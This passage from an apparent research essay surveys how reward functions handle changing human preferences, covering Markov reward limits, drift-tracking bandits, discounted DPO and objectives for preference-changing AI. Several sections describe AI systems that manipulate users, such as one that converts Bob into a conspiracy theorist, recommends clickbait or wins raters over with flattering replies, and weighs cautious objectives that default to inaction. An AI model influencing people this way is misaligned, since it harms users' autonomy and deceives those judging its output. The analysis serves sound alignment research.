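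Such cases are common, at least in small problems. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no Markov reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. In addition, they show that some goals have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This matters for drift because the way Alice's preferences change is part of her assistant's environment, so a reward function designed around one forecast of how she will change may express a different goal if the forecast is wrong.

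Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences over histories a Markov reward can express. Four of their five conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and these already guarantee a reward that may depend on the whole history. The fifth makes the reward Markov. It requires that when an event $t$ comes before a history $h$,

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

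with $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. An event can add a fixed amount and can make everything after it matter less, but it can't reverse the order of what follows.

A change of taste reverses the order. Suppose the event is the evening when the assistant soothes Alice's worries. The salad scores 1.5 more than the burger without that event and 1.5 less after it, so γ would have to be −1. A Markov reward defined only on conversations and meals therefore can't represent Alice's change of mind. If the record also includes her cognitive state at each meal, a burger eaten with March tastes counts as a different event from one eaten with January tastes, and each can have its own score. This is the defender's original move, and it works when each meal is scored by Alice's tastes at the time. It still fails if her final tastes are used to score every meal, because the value of a January burger then depends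 on what happens later.

Some goals violate the first four axioms and cannot be expressed even by a reward that depends on the whole history. One of these axioms, completeness, requires every pair of options to be comparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that encoding a goal as a reward therefore rules out incomparable values. A reward function will give relative weights to January Alice's health and March Alice's pleasure even if there is no fact about how the two compare.

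Another axiom, independence, rules out a natural compromise between the two Alices. Suppose the assistant should satisfy Alice's present tastes as far as possible while keeping the average score by her January tastes at zero or above. Plan A scores 5 by her present tastes and 0 by her January tastes. Plan B scores 10 and −1, so B breaks the rule and A is better. Now suppose a fair coin decides between each plan and a third plan, C, which scores 0 and 1. Mixing A with C gives averages of 2.5 and 0.5, while mixing B with C gives 5 and 0. Both mixtures satisfy the rule, so the one with B is better. But if each history had a single score and plans were ranked by their average, A would still be ahead after both plans were mixed equally with C. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example.

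Theorem 2 doesn't cover goals of this kind, because they depend on averages over all the histories a policy might produce, while $U(\xi)$ scores one history at a time. Two of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare include such conditions on the whole policy. A developer who had already found the best permitted policy could use the trick with 0 and −1 to write a reward that makes it optimal, but that reward would not help find the policy.

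Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, list several ways to state goals that can express more than a Markov reward, including constraints, strict priorities and formulas about the order of events. They also describe work from 2025 that adds a running total to the state, so a goal can require a total within a given range. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a list of Markov rewards can pick out any set of deterministic policies. To express Alice's wish for variety, one reward could count salads and another burgers, with a minimum of one each. The developers could likewise keep January's and March's scores as separate rewards, but they would still need a rule for choosing between plans when one does better on January's scores and another does better on March's.

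## Can a learner keep up with preferences that drift on their own?

Suppose the developers decide to score each meal by Alice's tastes at the time. The assistant still has to learn those tastes, and they may change before it has collected enough answers. If they would change in the same way whatever the assistant served, the difficulty is purely statistical. Researchers have worked out the least that any learner must lose because its estimates are out of date.

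### Measuring how far behind a learner falls

The usual setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner faces $K$ options for $T$ rounds. In each round it picks one option and sees a noisy reward for that option alone, so it has to keep trying the others to find out whether they are better.

Much of the older theory compares the learner with the single option that would have earned the most over the whole period. That benchmark is too easy when preferences change. If Alice prefers salads for the first half of the year and burgers for the second, an assistant that serves salads all year meets this benchmark despite serving the wrong meal for six months.

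Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, compared the learner with an oracle that knows the best option in every round. Let $\mu_t^k$ be the expected reward of option $k$ in round $t$, let $\mu_t^*$ be the highest of these, and let $k_t$ be the learner's pick. Dynamic regret is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu_t^* - \mu_t^{k_t}\right)\right]$$

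A learner keeps up in the long run if its dynamic regret per round shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. No learner can manage this if rewards may change without limit. Besbes and colleagues therefore gave the rewards a variation budget $V$, which caps the total amount of change:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_k\left|\mu_{t+1}^k-\mu_t^k\right|\le V$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an option that goes from worthless to perfect uses up one unit of the budget, whether the change happens overnight or over ten years. The learner doesn't know when the changes will come.

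### How much of the past to keep

Old observations help because they average out noise, but they may describe preferences that the person no longer has. A rough calculation shows how to balance the two. Suppose the learner throws away everything it knows every $\Delta$ rounds and starts again. Finding a good option costs about $\sqrt{K\Delta}$ in each block, and there are $T/\Delta$ blocks. A change in preferences can also leave the learner with the wrong option until the block ends, which costs up to about $V\Delta$ over the whole period. Together that makes

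$$T\sqrt{K/\Delta}+V\Delta$$

Longer blocks mean less searching but more staleness. The best length is about $K^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$ rounds, and the dynamic regret is then of order

$$V^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$$

Besbes and colleagues proved that no learner can guarantee a better rate. Their proof uses preferences that change between blocks of rounds. In each block, one option picked at random is slightly better than the rest, but its advantage is too small for a learner to identify it reliably before the block ends. The next block's best option is picked independently, so what the learner has already found out doesn't help in that block.

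*BECON* (2026) derives a similar rule for a system that averages its last $L$ observations while a person's priorities move a fraction $\rho$ of the way towards new ones at each step. Noise adds an error of about $A/\sqrt{L}$, where $A$ measures how noisy one observation is, and outdated observations add an error proportional to $\rho L$. The best $L$ is therefore about $(A/\rho)^{2/3}$. If preferences start to drift eight times as fast, the system should keep a quarter as much history, and its error will still double.

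### Learning from choices between two options

The people who supply data for reward models usually compare options instead of giving each one a reward. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, studied this version of the problem. In each round the learner offers two options, $a$ and $b$, and sees only which one wins. Let $P_t(a,b)$ be the probability that $a$ wins, and let $i^*$ be the best option in that round. The round then costs

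$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[P_t(i^*,a)+P_t(i^*,b)-1\right]$$

In January, Alice picks the salad over the burger 82% of the time. The assistant's penalty is 0 for offering her two salads, 0.16 for a salad and a burger, and 0.32 for two burgers. But it learns nothing about her ranking from offering two of the same meal, so it can only check whether her tastes have changed by sometimes offering a meal it believes is worse.

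Saha and Gupta had two copies of a bandit algorithm play against each other, with each copy putting more weight on options that won. After every round, each copy also gave a small share of its total weight back to every option. An option that has been losing for months therefore keeps enough weight to recover quickly if the person comes to like it. With a variation budget on the probabilities $P_t(a,b)$, the dynamic regret is again of order $V^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can guarantee a better rate.

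Dividing by $T$ gives a loss per round of about $(KV/T)^{1/3}$. The following figures assume ten options and a million rounds, and ignore constants. When Alice's chance of picking the salad falls from 82% to 18%, the change uses 0.64 units of the budget. A budget of $V=1$ allows one such reversal and part of another, and the loss is about 0.02 per round. A budget of $V=1{,}000$ allows a reversal roughly every 640 rounds, and the loss rises to about 0.2 per round, two-thirds of what the assistant would lose by offering Alice only burgers in January. With no drift, the loss would be about 0.003 per round.

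The guarantee disappears if $V$ grows in proportion to $T$, as it naturally would for someone whose tastes change at a steady pace all her life, because the loss per round then stays the same however long the learner continues. The size of that loss depends heavily on the pace. The formula gives about 0.09 if Alice reverses her preference every 10,000 rounds, but 0.4 if she does so every 100 rounds, which is more than the assistant could lose by always offering the wrong meal.

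A million rounds is also unrealistic for one person, since Alice would need about 270 years at ten choices a day. With 1,000 choices and a single reversal, the formula gives a loss of about 0.19 per round, although the missing constants could matter a lot with so few rounds. An assistant that learned only from Alice would therefore have trouble following her. It would have to use what it had learned about other people, or assume that meals with similar features appeal to her for similar reasons.

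These are worst-case results, and ordinary drift may be easier to handle. In simulations with random drift, the regret of Saha and Gupta's algorithm grew at the predicted rate, but an older algorithm with no guarantee against drift did nearly as well. Some drift is also predictable. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) makes the reward depend on the user, the item and the time period. If Alice wants coffee every morning and wine every evening, a variation budget has to cover two large changes a day, but a learner that takes the time of day as an input can treat her preferences as fixed.

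### When nobody knows how fast preferences will change

The learner has to know $V$ in advance to choose the best block length. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu point out in *Hedging the Drift* (2019) that this means knowing something about the future. Their learner uses only observations from a recent window and restarts at regular intervals. A second bandit algorithm chooses the window length for each interval, based on the rewards received so far with each length.

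Ignoring the number of options, the regret is of order $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}+T^{3/4}$, and the extra $T^{3/4}$ term is modest. Over a million rounds it adds about 0.03 per round, and it is the larger term only when $V$ is below about 30. According to Cheung and colleagues, other researchers later removed the extra term for the basic problem with $K$ options.

For pairwise choices, how well a learner can keep up depends on how orderly the person's preferences are. Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, list an algorithm that achieves the optimal rate without knowing $V$. It requires that the options have a single ranking at each moment and that the choice probabilities fit this ranking in certain ways. The Bradley-Terry model meets these conditions, but real people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Suk and Agarwal allow such cycles among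 the options below the best one, but their rate is then slower, with a main term of order $V^{1/4}K^{1/2}T^{3/4}$. For ten options, a million rounds and $V=1$, that term alone gives a regret of 0.1 per round, compared with 0.02 under the stricter conditions.

Variation budgets can also overstate how hard a problem is. If soup and salad keep trading first place by tiny margins, an assistant that always serves salad loses almost nothing. If Alice's ranking of two meals she would never order keeps changing, the assistant loses nothing. Suk and Agarwal therefore also measure drift by counting only changes after which every option has done badly over some stretch of time. Their algorithm adapts to this count without knowing it in advance.

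### Training a language model on dated comparisons

A chatbot can give too many different replies for a learner to try each one. Learners therefore usually describe each reply by $d$ features and learn a weight for each feature, so that feedback on one reply also helps them estimate the value of similar replies. *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) does this for a family of models that includes logistic choice, the formula behind Bradley-Terry. If $P$ is the total change in the feature weights, the dynamic regret over $T$ rounds is of order $d^{3/4}P^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. The method needs constant memory and computation per round.

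All of these learners keep adjusting while people use them. Son and colleagues' method, Non-Stationary DPO (NS-DPO), instead applies direct preference optimisation to a stored set of comparisons and does all its tracking before release. It requires the time of each comparison. The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same, except that each score now depends on time, where $r(x,a,t)$ is the score of reply $a$ to prompt $x$ at time $t$.

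Ordinary direct preference optimisation gives old and new comparisons equal weight. NS-DPO multiplies the influence of a comparison from time $t$ by $\gamma^{T-t-1}$, where $T$ is the present and the discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so the newest comparisons count in full and older ones count less. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, NS-DPO gets closer to the ordinary method.

Son and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which scores are weighted sums of $d$ features. They assumed that the weights move a total distance of at most $B$, that the developer knows $B$, and that every time step supplies a similar number of comparisons. They recommend the discount

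$$\gamma = 1-\sqrt{\frac{B}{dT}}$$

With $n$ comparisons, the bound on the expected reward lost at time $T$ is of order $d\,B^{1/2}n^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the total drift $B$ stays the same, sixteen times as much data halves the bound. But data collected over a longer period usually contains more drift, and the bound shrinks only if $B$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$. If preferences drift steadily, $B$ is proportional to $n$, so collecting data for longer does not improve the bound.

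The bound also can't hold for every kind of drift that the assumptions allow. Suppose Alice changes her mind just after the developers stop collecting data and just before time $T$. None of the comparisons reflects the change, so no method can learn it, however large $n$ is. Yet one such change leaves $B$ fixed, so the bound would still shrink to zero as $n$ grows. The problem seems to come from a step in the proof that treats the error at the final date as an average over dates. That works if the drift is steady, but not if most of it comes at the end. The result is therefore best read as covering drift that is spread over the period.

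A simulation by Son and colleagues shows what the discount does in practice. It had eight features and 100 time steps, with 20 comparisons per step. The weights stayed fixed for the first third, rotated to new values during the middle third, and then stayed fixed again. There were four pairs of weights, and each pair turned through a quarter circle, so the total distance was $\sqrt{4}\times\pi/2=\pi$. The recommended discount is therefore

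$$\gamma = 1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8\times100}}\approx 0.94$$

At this rate, a comparison loses half its influence in about 11 steps. Comparisons made after the weights had settled make up about 89% of the total influence, while one from the end of the first period has just over 1% of the influence of a new one. The exact discount hardly mattered, since accuracy stayed above 80% for values from 0.5 to 0.97, although lower values took longer to train.

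### Tests on simulated drift

Son and colleagues also trained a version of the language model Llama 2 on three datasets with artificial drift. One used survey answers on global issues. Its early comparisons reflected opinion in the United States, its late ones reflected opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil, and those in between reflected a gradually shifting mixture. On new questions, NS-DPO predicted the later country's preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored dates and 50% for guessing. Adding the date to the prompt during ordinary training made no meaningful difference.

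This is a real improvement, but the chatbot still made many mistakes. Some may have been unavoidable, because the labels came from each country's probabilities and so were partly random. The test also favoured NS-DPO in one respect, because it included only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points.

Another test simulated a sudden change in preferences by switching reward models partway through the data. When the switch came late and affected most of the comparisons, NS-DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary methods, which had mostly learned the old preferences. When the switch affected 70% of the comparisons or fewer, the ordinary methods did about as well as NS-DPO. With no drift, NS-DPO matched the ordinary methods, so discounting did not reduce accuracy in that test.

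In the last dataset, the reward changed from helpfulness to safety. NS-DPO beat ordinary training by more than 10 points when the change was gradual. (The published formula for the mixture appears to have its weights reversed, presumably a misprint.) For sudden changes in this dataset, Son and colleagues used the date of the change, which a developer would not normally know, to calculate the discount.

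In the simulation and both gradual tests, preferences stopped changing for about the last third of the data. The results show that the method can recover from a change that is already over. They are weaker evidence that it can keep up with someone whose preferences are still changing when the developers release the chatbot. They also don't show how quickly real people drift, because the tests used differences between countries and between reward models as a substitute for a person changing her mind.

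### Forgetting only what has changed

Someone who used to want short answers and now wants long ones probably still wants them to be true, but discounting by date treats everything the system has learned about that person as equally likely to be out of date. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes forgetting only what has become wrong. Its system chooses among replies from different language models and records how much evidence it has about each combination of features. In standard methods of this kind, confidence can only grow, so the system eventually stops testing its estimates.

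PEARL also keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user. When a new error is larger than that average, the system lowers its confidence about the features involved and becomes more likely to vary them in its replies. If a user's preferred length changes, it tests different lengths again but keeps its estimate of their preferred formality.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested this on ratings of 21 language models by 1,500 people, after artificially reversing some preferences. With moderate drift, PEARL scored 4.0 points higher than a system that always chose the reply it predicted would do best, and 2.5 points higher than the best competing neural method. It beat methods that forget everything at the same rate by 3 to 10 points. A model that never updated scored 0.480, while choosing at random scored 0.537. An out-of-date model can therefore do worse than random choice,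 because it keeps choosing what the person has stopped liking.

The system can react after a single interaction, since the latest error makes up 70% of the running average. It reacts to surprising ratings without testing whether the user's preferences have changed, so one careless rating can set off the same response as a real change of mind. This does little harm as long as the response is to experiment a bit more.

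A learner seems to need to experiment to keep up with drifting preferences. *PREFER* (2026) describes a system that selects evidence from product reviews to write personalised summaries. In one test, a simulated user's interest moved gradually from one aspect of a product to another. Two versions of the system lagged behind the change, because feedback arrives only after the user has seen a summary. The version that chose its evidence partly at random recovered better, while the other stayed closer to its early choices.

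The assistant must therefore occasionally offer Alice a burger after she has asked it not to. Under the theory's assumptions, the offer loses a little reward but doesn't tempt her.

### What the learner is keeping up with

A learner can therefore, in principle, keep up with preferences that drift on their own, provided that they change slowly compared with how often people answer questions. This supports the defender's claim on the learning test. It is weaker evidence that present systems could follow a particular person, because the guarantees need long records and the experiments used artificial changes. The kidney study found only modest drift over a week or so, which would be easy to follow if people answered dozens of questions a day, but nobody knows how typical that drift is.

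The guarantees also depend on what counts as an error. Dynamic regret compares each choice with the best one under the reward function of that moment, so an assistant has no regret if it serves Alice the burger she wants in March, but accumulates regret with every meal if it keeps to her January instruction. The mathematics doesn't show that keeping to the instruction is wrong, because that assumption is built into the definition of regret.

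Son and colleagues openly say that they chose to treat present preferences as "the most important", and they suggest that the same method could target another date by giving less weight to comparisons made long before or after it. The developers could use it to estimate January Alice's preferences as easily as March Alice's, so they need a reason from outside the method for choosing a date.

Discounting would also weaken Alice's January instruction to refuse unhealthy food, even if she had meant it to be binding. NS-DPO would treat a comparison that expressed the instruction as old evidence about what she wants now. With daily time steps and a discount of 0.94, that comparison would have about 2% of the influence of a new one after two months.

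## What do different ways of scoring changing preferences tell a system to do?

Even if the developers knew Alice's tastes on every past and future date, they would still have to decide which date's tastes to use when scoring each meal. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding and concluded that each one either leads to influence that people would object to or makes the system too cautious to be much use.

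### Several reward functions for one person

The comparison uses the Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP. It adds to an ordinary MDP a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states that the person can be in, with a separate reward function $R_\theta$ for each. The transition function becomes

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

so an action can change the world, the person or both.

Each reward function can score every step, including steps when the person is in a different cognitive state. January Alice's reward function can score a burger in March, and March Alice's can score the salads she ate in January. For any fixed $\theta$, some policy has the highest expected total of $R_\theta$. If a single policy is best for every $\theta$ that the person could reach, it is the obvious one to use. Otherwise, the DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous. Different scores alone don't create ambiguity, because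 March Alice might enjoy all food more than January Alice did and still rank the meals in the same order.

To resolve an ambiguity, the developers have to choose a trajectory utility $U(\xi)$, which Theorem 2 takes as given.

### What happens to Bob

A system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. At first, he scores each step at which the system does nothing 10 and each step at which it shows him conspiracy theories −100. Once converted, he scores doing nothing −100 and showing the theories 100. One showing converts him by the next step, and one step without the theories changes him back. The case is normatively ambiguous because the original Bob wants the system never to show the theories, while the converted Bob wants it always to show them.

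Three scoring rules give three different pictures. Real-time reward scores each step by the preferences Bob has when the step begins. Initial reward scores every step by the preferences he started with, and final reward scores every step by the preferences he ends up with. Over three steps, some of the possible plans score as follows:

| Plan | Real-time | Initial | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, nothing, nothing | 30 | 30 | 30 |
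| Nothing, show, show | 10 | −190 | 100 |
| Show, nothing, nothing | −190 | −80 | −80 |
| Show, show, show | 100 | −300 | 300 |

No plan outside the table scores higher than the best one in any column. A system that optimises initial reward leaves Bob alone, while a system that optimises either of the other objectives converts him at once and keeps him converted.

Under real-time reward, conversion works like an investment. Showing the theories costs 110 at the first step compared with doing nothing, because Bob gives −100 instead of 10. At every later step it gains 90, because the converted Bob gives 100 instead of 10. Over $H$ steps the totals are

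$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200 \quad\text{for always showing, and}\quad 10H \quad\text{for doing nothing.}$$

With two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and showing scores 0. Showing scores higher from three steps on, and over ten steps it scores 800, compared with 100 for doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about influence over long horizons.

Under final reward, the system does better by showing Bob the theories even when there is only one step. Showing them converts Bob, who then gives that step 100, whereas he gives it 10 if the system does nothing. Only his preferences at the end count, so the score ignores his original objection.

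Initial reward protects Bob only because the developers fitted the reward model before his conversion. If he had already been a conspiracy theorist by then, the best policy would be to show him the theories forever. Even if he later lost interest by chance and asked the system to stop, it would still score each showing at 100 and would draw him back in. Fitting a new reward model may not end this lock-in, because a converted Bob will ask for the theories again.

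### Numbers that Bob's choices don't reveal

The case for converting Bob under real-time reward depends on how high the converted Bob's scores are compared with the original Bob's. Bradley-Terry fixes only the differences between scores within each cognitive state. If we subtract 95 from both of the converted Bob's scores, they become 5 for the theories and −195 for doing nothing. The difference is still 200, so the model predicts the same choices. But a converted step is now worth 5 and an ordinary one 10, so the system does not convert Bob, however long the horizon.

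Real-time reward can even favour an action that every version of a person opposes. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person initially rates inaction 5 and influence 0. Once influenced, the person rates inaction 25 and influence 20. Both versions prefer inaction by 5 points, so they agree on what the system should do. But over three steps, inaction scores only 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

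A defender could reply that the influenced person is much happier, and that a good assistant would bring this about. That would be a serious argument if the scores measured happiness on a common scale. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect the judgement both versions of the person share, since any case for becoming the happier person ought to show up in both versions' scores. The comparison data can't settle the dispute, because they provide no common scale.

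Another defence is that Bob should have scored conversion lower than −100 if he really dreaded it. To prevent it over ten steps, his score would have to be below −800, and over longer periods lower still. But a converted Bob who wanted to stay converted could raise his own scores in response, and the original Bob would then have to lower his again. Treating the scores as votes gives both Bobs a reason to exaggerate without limit.

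### Derek gets what he wanted

A case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit suggests that a snapshot target isn't always the safe choice, even though initial reward leaves the original Bob alone. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will find that he dislikes the life.

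An assistant that maximises initial reward pushes Derek into poetry and keeps him there, because that is what he wanted when he supplied the reward function. Once he is a poet, he scores each step −10. Changing that score to −1,000 wouldn't change the assistant's policy, since its objective doesn't include the scores he gives as a poet. Optimising a snapshot of a user's preferences can therefore produce arbitrarily bad results as measured by real-time reward.

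Some readers will think the assistant is right, at least for a while. Derek said he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and people often admire those who keep to a hard ambition. The assistant's position is harder to defend after ten years, when Derek no longer has that ambition.

With real-time reward, the assistant leaves Derek alone. With final reward, it pushes him until the last step and then stops, so that he again admires poets when he does the scoring.

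Derek's case also suggests that a system can have a reason to change preferences even if it ignores all later ones. His assistant changes his preferences because the life he wanted happens to change people. In a stranger example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. Under initial reward, the best policy is to make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, but rates his situation −5 instead of −1 because he worries and still misses his target.

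*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms (2026)* makes a related objection to snapshots. A system that learns only from past preferences gives no weight to a person's future selves, and may keep people from experiences that would have helped them grow. In the paper's simulations, stronger anchoring to past preferences consistently lowered the population's utility. Updating the system's model of the user quickly may recover some of that loss. The simulations are some evidence against snapshots, but designing any such simulation requires deciding whose preferences define utility at each moment, which is the question at issue.

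### The eight objectives

The remaining objectives are meant to avoid both Bob's outcome and Derek's. Three of them need a baseline, which Carroll and colleagues call the inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. Under it, the system always does nothing, and the person's cognitive state develops as it would without the system. In the formulas below, $R_\theta$ stands for $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, and the system maximises the expected value of each sum.

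| Objective | Formula | Rationale | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$ | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$ | People judge best in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$ | Changing the person can't change the scoring | Lock-in, and lasting dissatisfaction |
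| Natural-shifts reward | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta$ | People should be free to change as they would have anyway | No credit for helping people change for the better, and Derek still becomes a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$, using only policies under which $\theta$ develops as it would under $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ | With influence ruled out, the system can safely please the person | Inaction is often the only policy left |
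| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}$ for the present step only | A system that ignores the future won't plan to exploit it | It ignores later harm and can do less |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}$ for a chosen $\theta^*$ | One cognitive state gives the right judgements | Somebody has to identify that state |
| ParetoUD | No single sum (explained below) | Every version of the person should accept the result | Inaction is often the only policy left |

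Natural-shifts reward fixes one fault of the snapshot. If Alice would have moved from salads to burgers on her own, the assistant scores March meals by the tastes she would have had in March. But Derek would have kept his ambition if nobody had encouraged him, so for him natural-shifts reward is the same as initial reward.

Read literally, constrained real-time reward excludes most of what makes an assistant useful, because the cognitive states it covers include beliefs and emotions as well as tastes. If the assistant tells Alice that a restaurant has closed, she believes something she might not have believed otherwise, and the policy breaks the constraint. A developer could apply the constraint only to tastes and values, but would then need a way to separate these from beliefs, and Alice's choices alone don't provide one.

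A myopic system can still influence people when the influence increases reward immediately. A recommender that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait if people click on it, since the loss of trust comes later. Optimising initial reward also leads to clickbait, because it keeps scoring the clickbait by the preferences the user had before becoming disillusioned.

It isn't always clear which objective an existing method follows, because the answer can depend on what counts as a step. In standard RLHF for chatbots, a rater reads a whole reply before judging it. If each fragment of text is a step, the objective resembles final reward, because a flattering or authoritative reply can win the rater over by the time they reach the end. If the whole reply is a single step, the objective looks myopic, because training improves one reply at a time.

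Carroll and colleagues can draw such parallels only by assuming that the system can tell what cognitive state a person is in, that everyone changes in the same ways, and that training covers the situations the system will meet. Without these assumptions, the learned reward is a mixture of many people's judgements at different times. A system trained on it is then optimising a kind of privileged reward that doesn't represent any one person.

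### Acting only when every version agrees

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, avoids choosing between versions of the person by requiring all of them to agree. Write $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the total that policy $\pi$ earns on average when $R_\theta$ alone scores every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta.$$

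ParetoUD first requires every version of the person, each with its own preferences $\theta$, to consider the policy at least as good as having no system. Inaction always qualifies because it is equivalent to having no system. To find something better where possible, ParetoUD then discards any qualifying policy if another is at least as good for every $\theta$ and better for at least one.

ParetoUD works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to take either path. The undecided Taylor likes both careers equally, Taylor the cook would prefer cooking, and Taylor the teacher would prefer teaching. No policy is best under all three sets of preferences, but staying undecided is the worst outcome under each of them. ParetoUD therefore permits persuasion towards either career but doesn't favour either.

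It also avoids the problem of the missing common scale. Each comparison uses the same reward function on both sides, so adding 95 to all of one version's scores, or doubling them, doesn't change the result of any comparison.

In Bob's case, ParetoUD allows only inaction. Each time the system shows him the theories, the total for the original Bob, who therefore vetoes any policy that ever shows them, falls by 110. He does so even though the converted Bob would gain 200 each time. In Derek's case, the version of him who dislikes being a poet vetoes any encouragement.

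ParetoUD gives a veto to every version of the person that the system *could* produce, including those it never will. Suppose a very persuasive assistant could convince Alice that vegetables are poisonous. That version of Alice would object to every salad, so ParetoUD would forbid the assistant to order one, even if Alice asked for it and the assistant would never mislead her. As systems become more persuasive, they can reach more cognitive states, and ParetoUD permits less. The developers could exclude states that result from deception, but they would then have to say which changes of mind are legitimate, a question ParetoUD was meant to avoid.

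The rule can also be too permissive. In Charlie's case it allows the assistant to frighten him into drinking more, because two units of water are closer than one to every target he might have. His anxiety comes with the higher target, so each reward function subtracts the same amount for anxiety under both policies, and anxiety doesn't affect the comparison. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess. They acknowledge that their reward functions cannot directly score the change from one cognitive state to another, so the calculation leaves out a wish not to become an anxious person.

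*Constructive Alignment* argues that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, and that this kind of robustness makes alignment trivial. The paper proposes letting the system influence people within limits. One limit is that the person should endorse the whole course of events, judged by their final preferences. The converted Bob would gladly endorse it, so this limit doesn't protect him. The proposal therefore has to rely on its separate restrictions on how far a system may change someone.

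### Why Diana's case matters

Diana, the tired woman whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, has exactly the same numbers as Bob. Any objective that uses only these numbers must therefore treat her as it treats Bob:

| Objective | Bob | Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert | Nudge | Leave alone |
| Final | Convert | Nudge | Push, then stop at the last step |
| Initial | Leave alone | Leave alone | Push |
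| Natural-shifts | Leave alone | Leave alone | Push |
| Constrained real-time | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic | Leave alone | Leave alone | Push |
| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Privileged reward is missing because its result depends on the chosen $\theta^*$. A developer could choose the original Bob's preferences and the energised Diana's, but would be using knowledge of conspiracy theories and exercise that isn't in the model. That is feasible for two cases, but a social media feed can influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics all at once, and nobody could choose separately for every change it might cause.

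How much this proves depends on how sure we are that the trainer should nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues hesitate, because the tired Diana may have every right not to be bothered. They consider leaving her alone roughly acceptable and nudging her hard to judge. By that assessment, a system that leaves both people alone makes no clear mistake, and the only harm is that Diana misses some exercise. A reader has to think the trainer really ought to nudge her to conclude from the two cases that the numbers aren't enough to decide what a system should do.

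The strength of an objection doesn't reliably show whether a change is a good one. Someone addicted to a drug may fiercely resist a treatment that they will later be grateful for, while a gambling app may meet hardly any resistance at first. A rule that permitted influence over mild objections would therefore fail in cases like these, although it might separate Diana's case from Bob's. Few people object to a reminder to exercise as strongly as Bob objects to conspiracy theories, so the tired Diana might in practice give a nudge only −5.

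### A house that lasts ten years

Bob, Derek and Diana all change because of something the system does. The ambiguity remains even when preferences drift independently of the system, at least when a choice has lasting results.

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to have her house painted, and she won't be able to afford another coat for ten years. Today she scores each year in a yellow house at 3 and each year in a white one at 1. In two years her tastes will reverse, whatever the assistant does and whatever colour the house is. The totals are as follows:

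| Scoring rule | Yellow | White |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 30 | 10 |
| Real-time reward | 14 | 26 |
| Final reward | 10 | 30 |

Today's Alice wants yellow for all ten years and the later Alice wants white, so the case is normatively ambiguous even though the system doesn't influence her preferences. Natural-shifts and constrained real-time reward give the same answer as real-time reward, since there is no influence to exclude. Myopic reward counts only the first year, so it favours yellow. If inaction means leaving the walls bare, which both versions of Alice score at 0, ParetoUD permits either colour and gives no way to choose between them.

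The instruction to do what Alice wants at the time is now ambiguous, because she wants yellow when she gives the order but will want white for most of the time she lives in the house. With a dinner, ordering and eating are an hour apart, so the difference rarely matters. A defender of the tracking target could also let Alice choose each dinner by her preferences at the time, but the same coat of paint has to serve both her earlier and later preferences.

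Real-time reward handles this case better than Bob's, because with independent drift only the differences between scores matter, and Bradley-Terry provides those. But the result still depends on the strength of each preference. If the later Alice preferred white by only 0.2 a year, her eight years would add 1.6 in favour of white, less than the 4 that the first two years would add in favour of yellow. Bradley-Terry measures strength by how consistently a person chooses, so this comparison assumes Alice answers equally carefully in both periods. If she became more careless with age, her later preferences would look weaker than they were.

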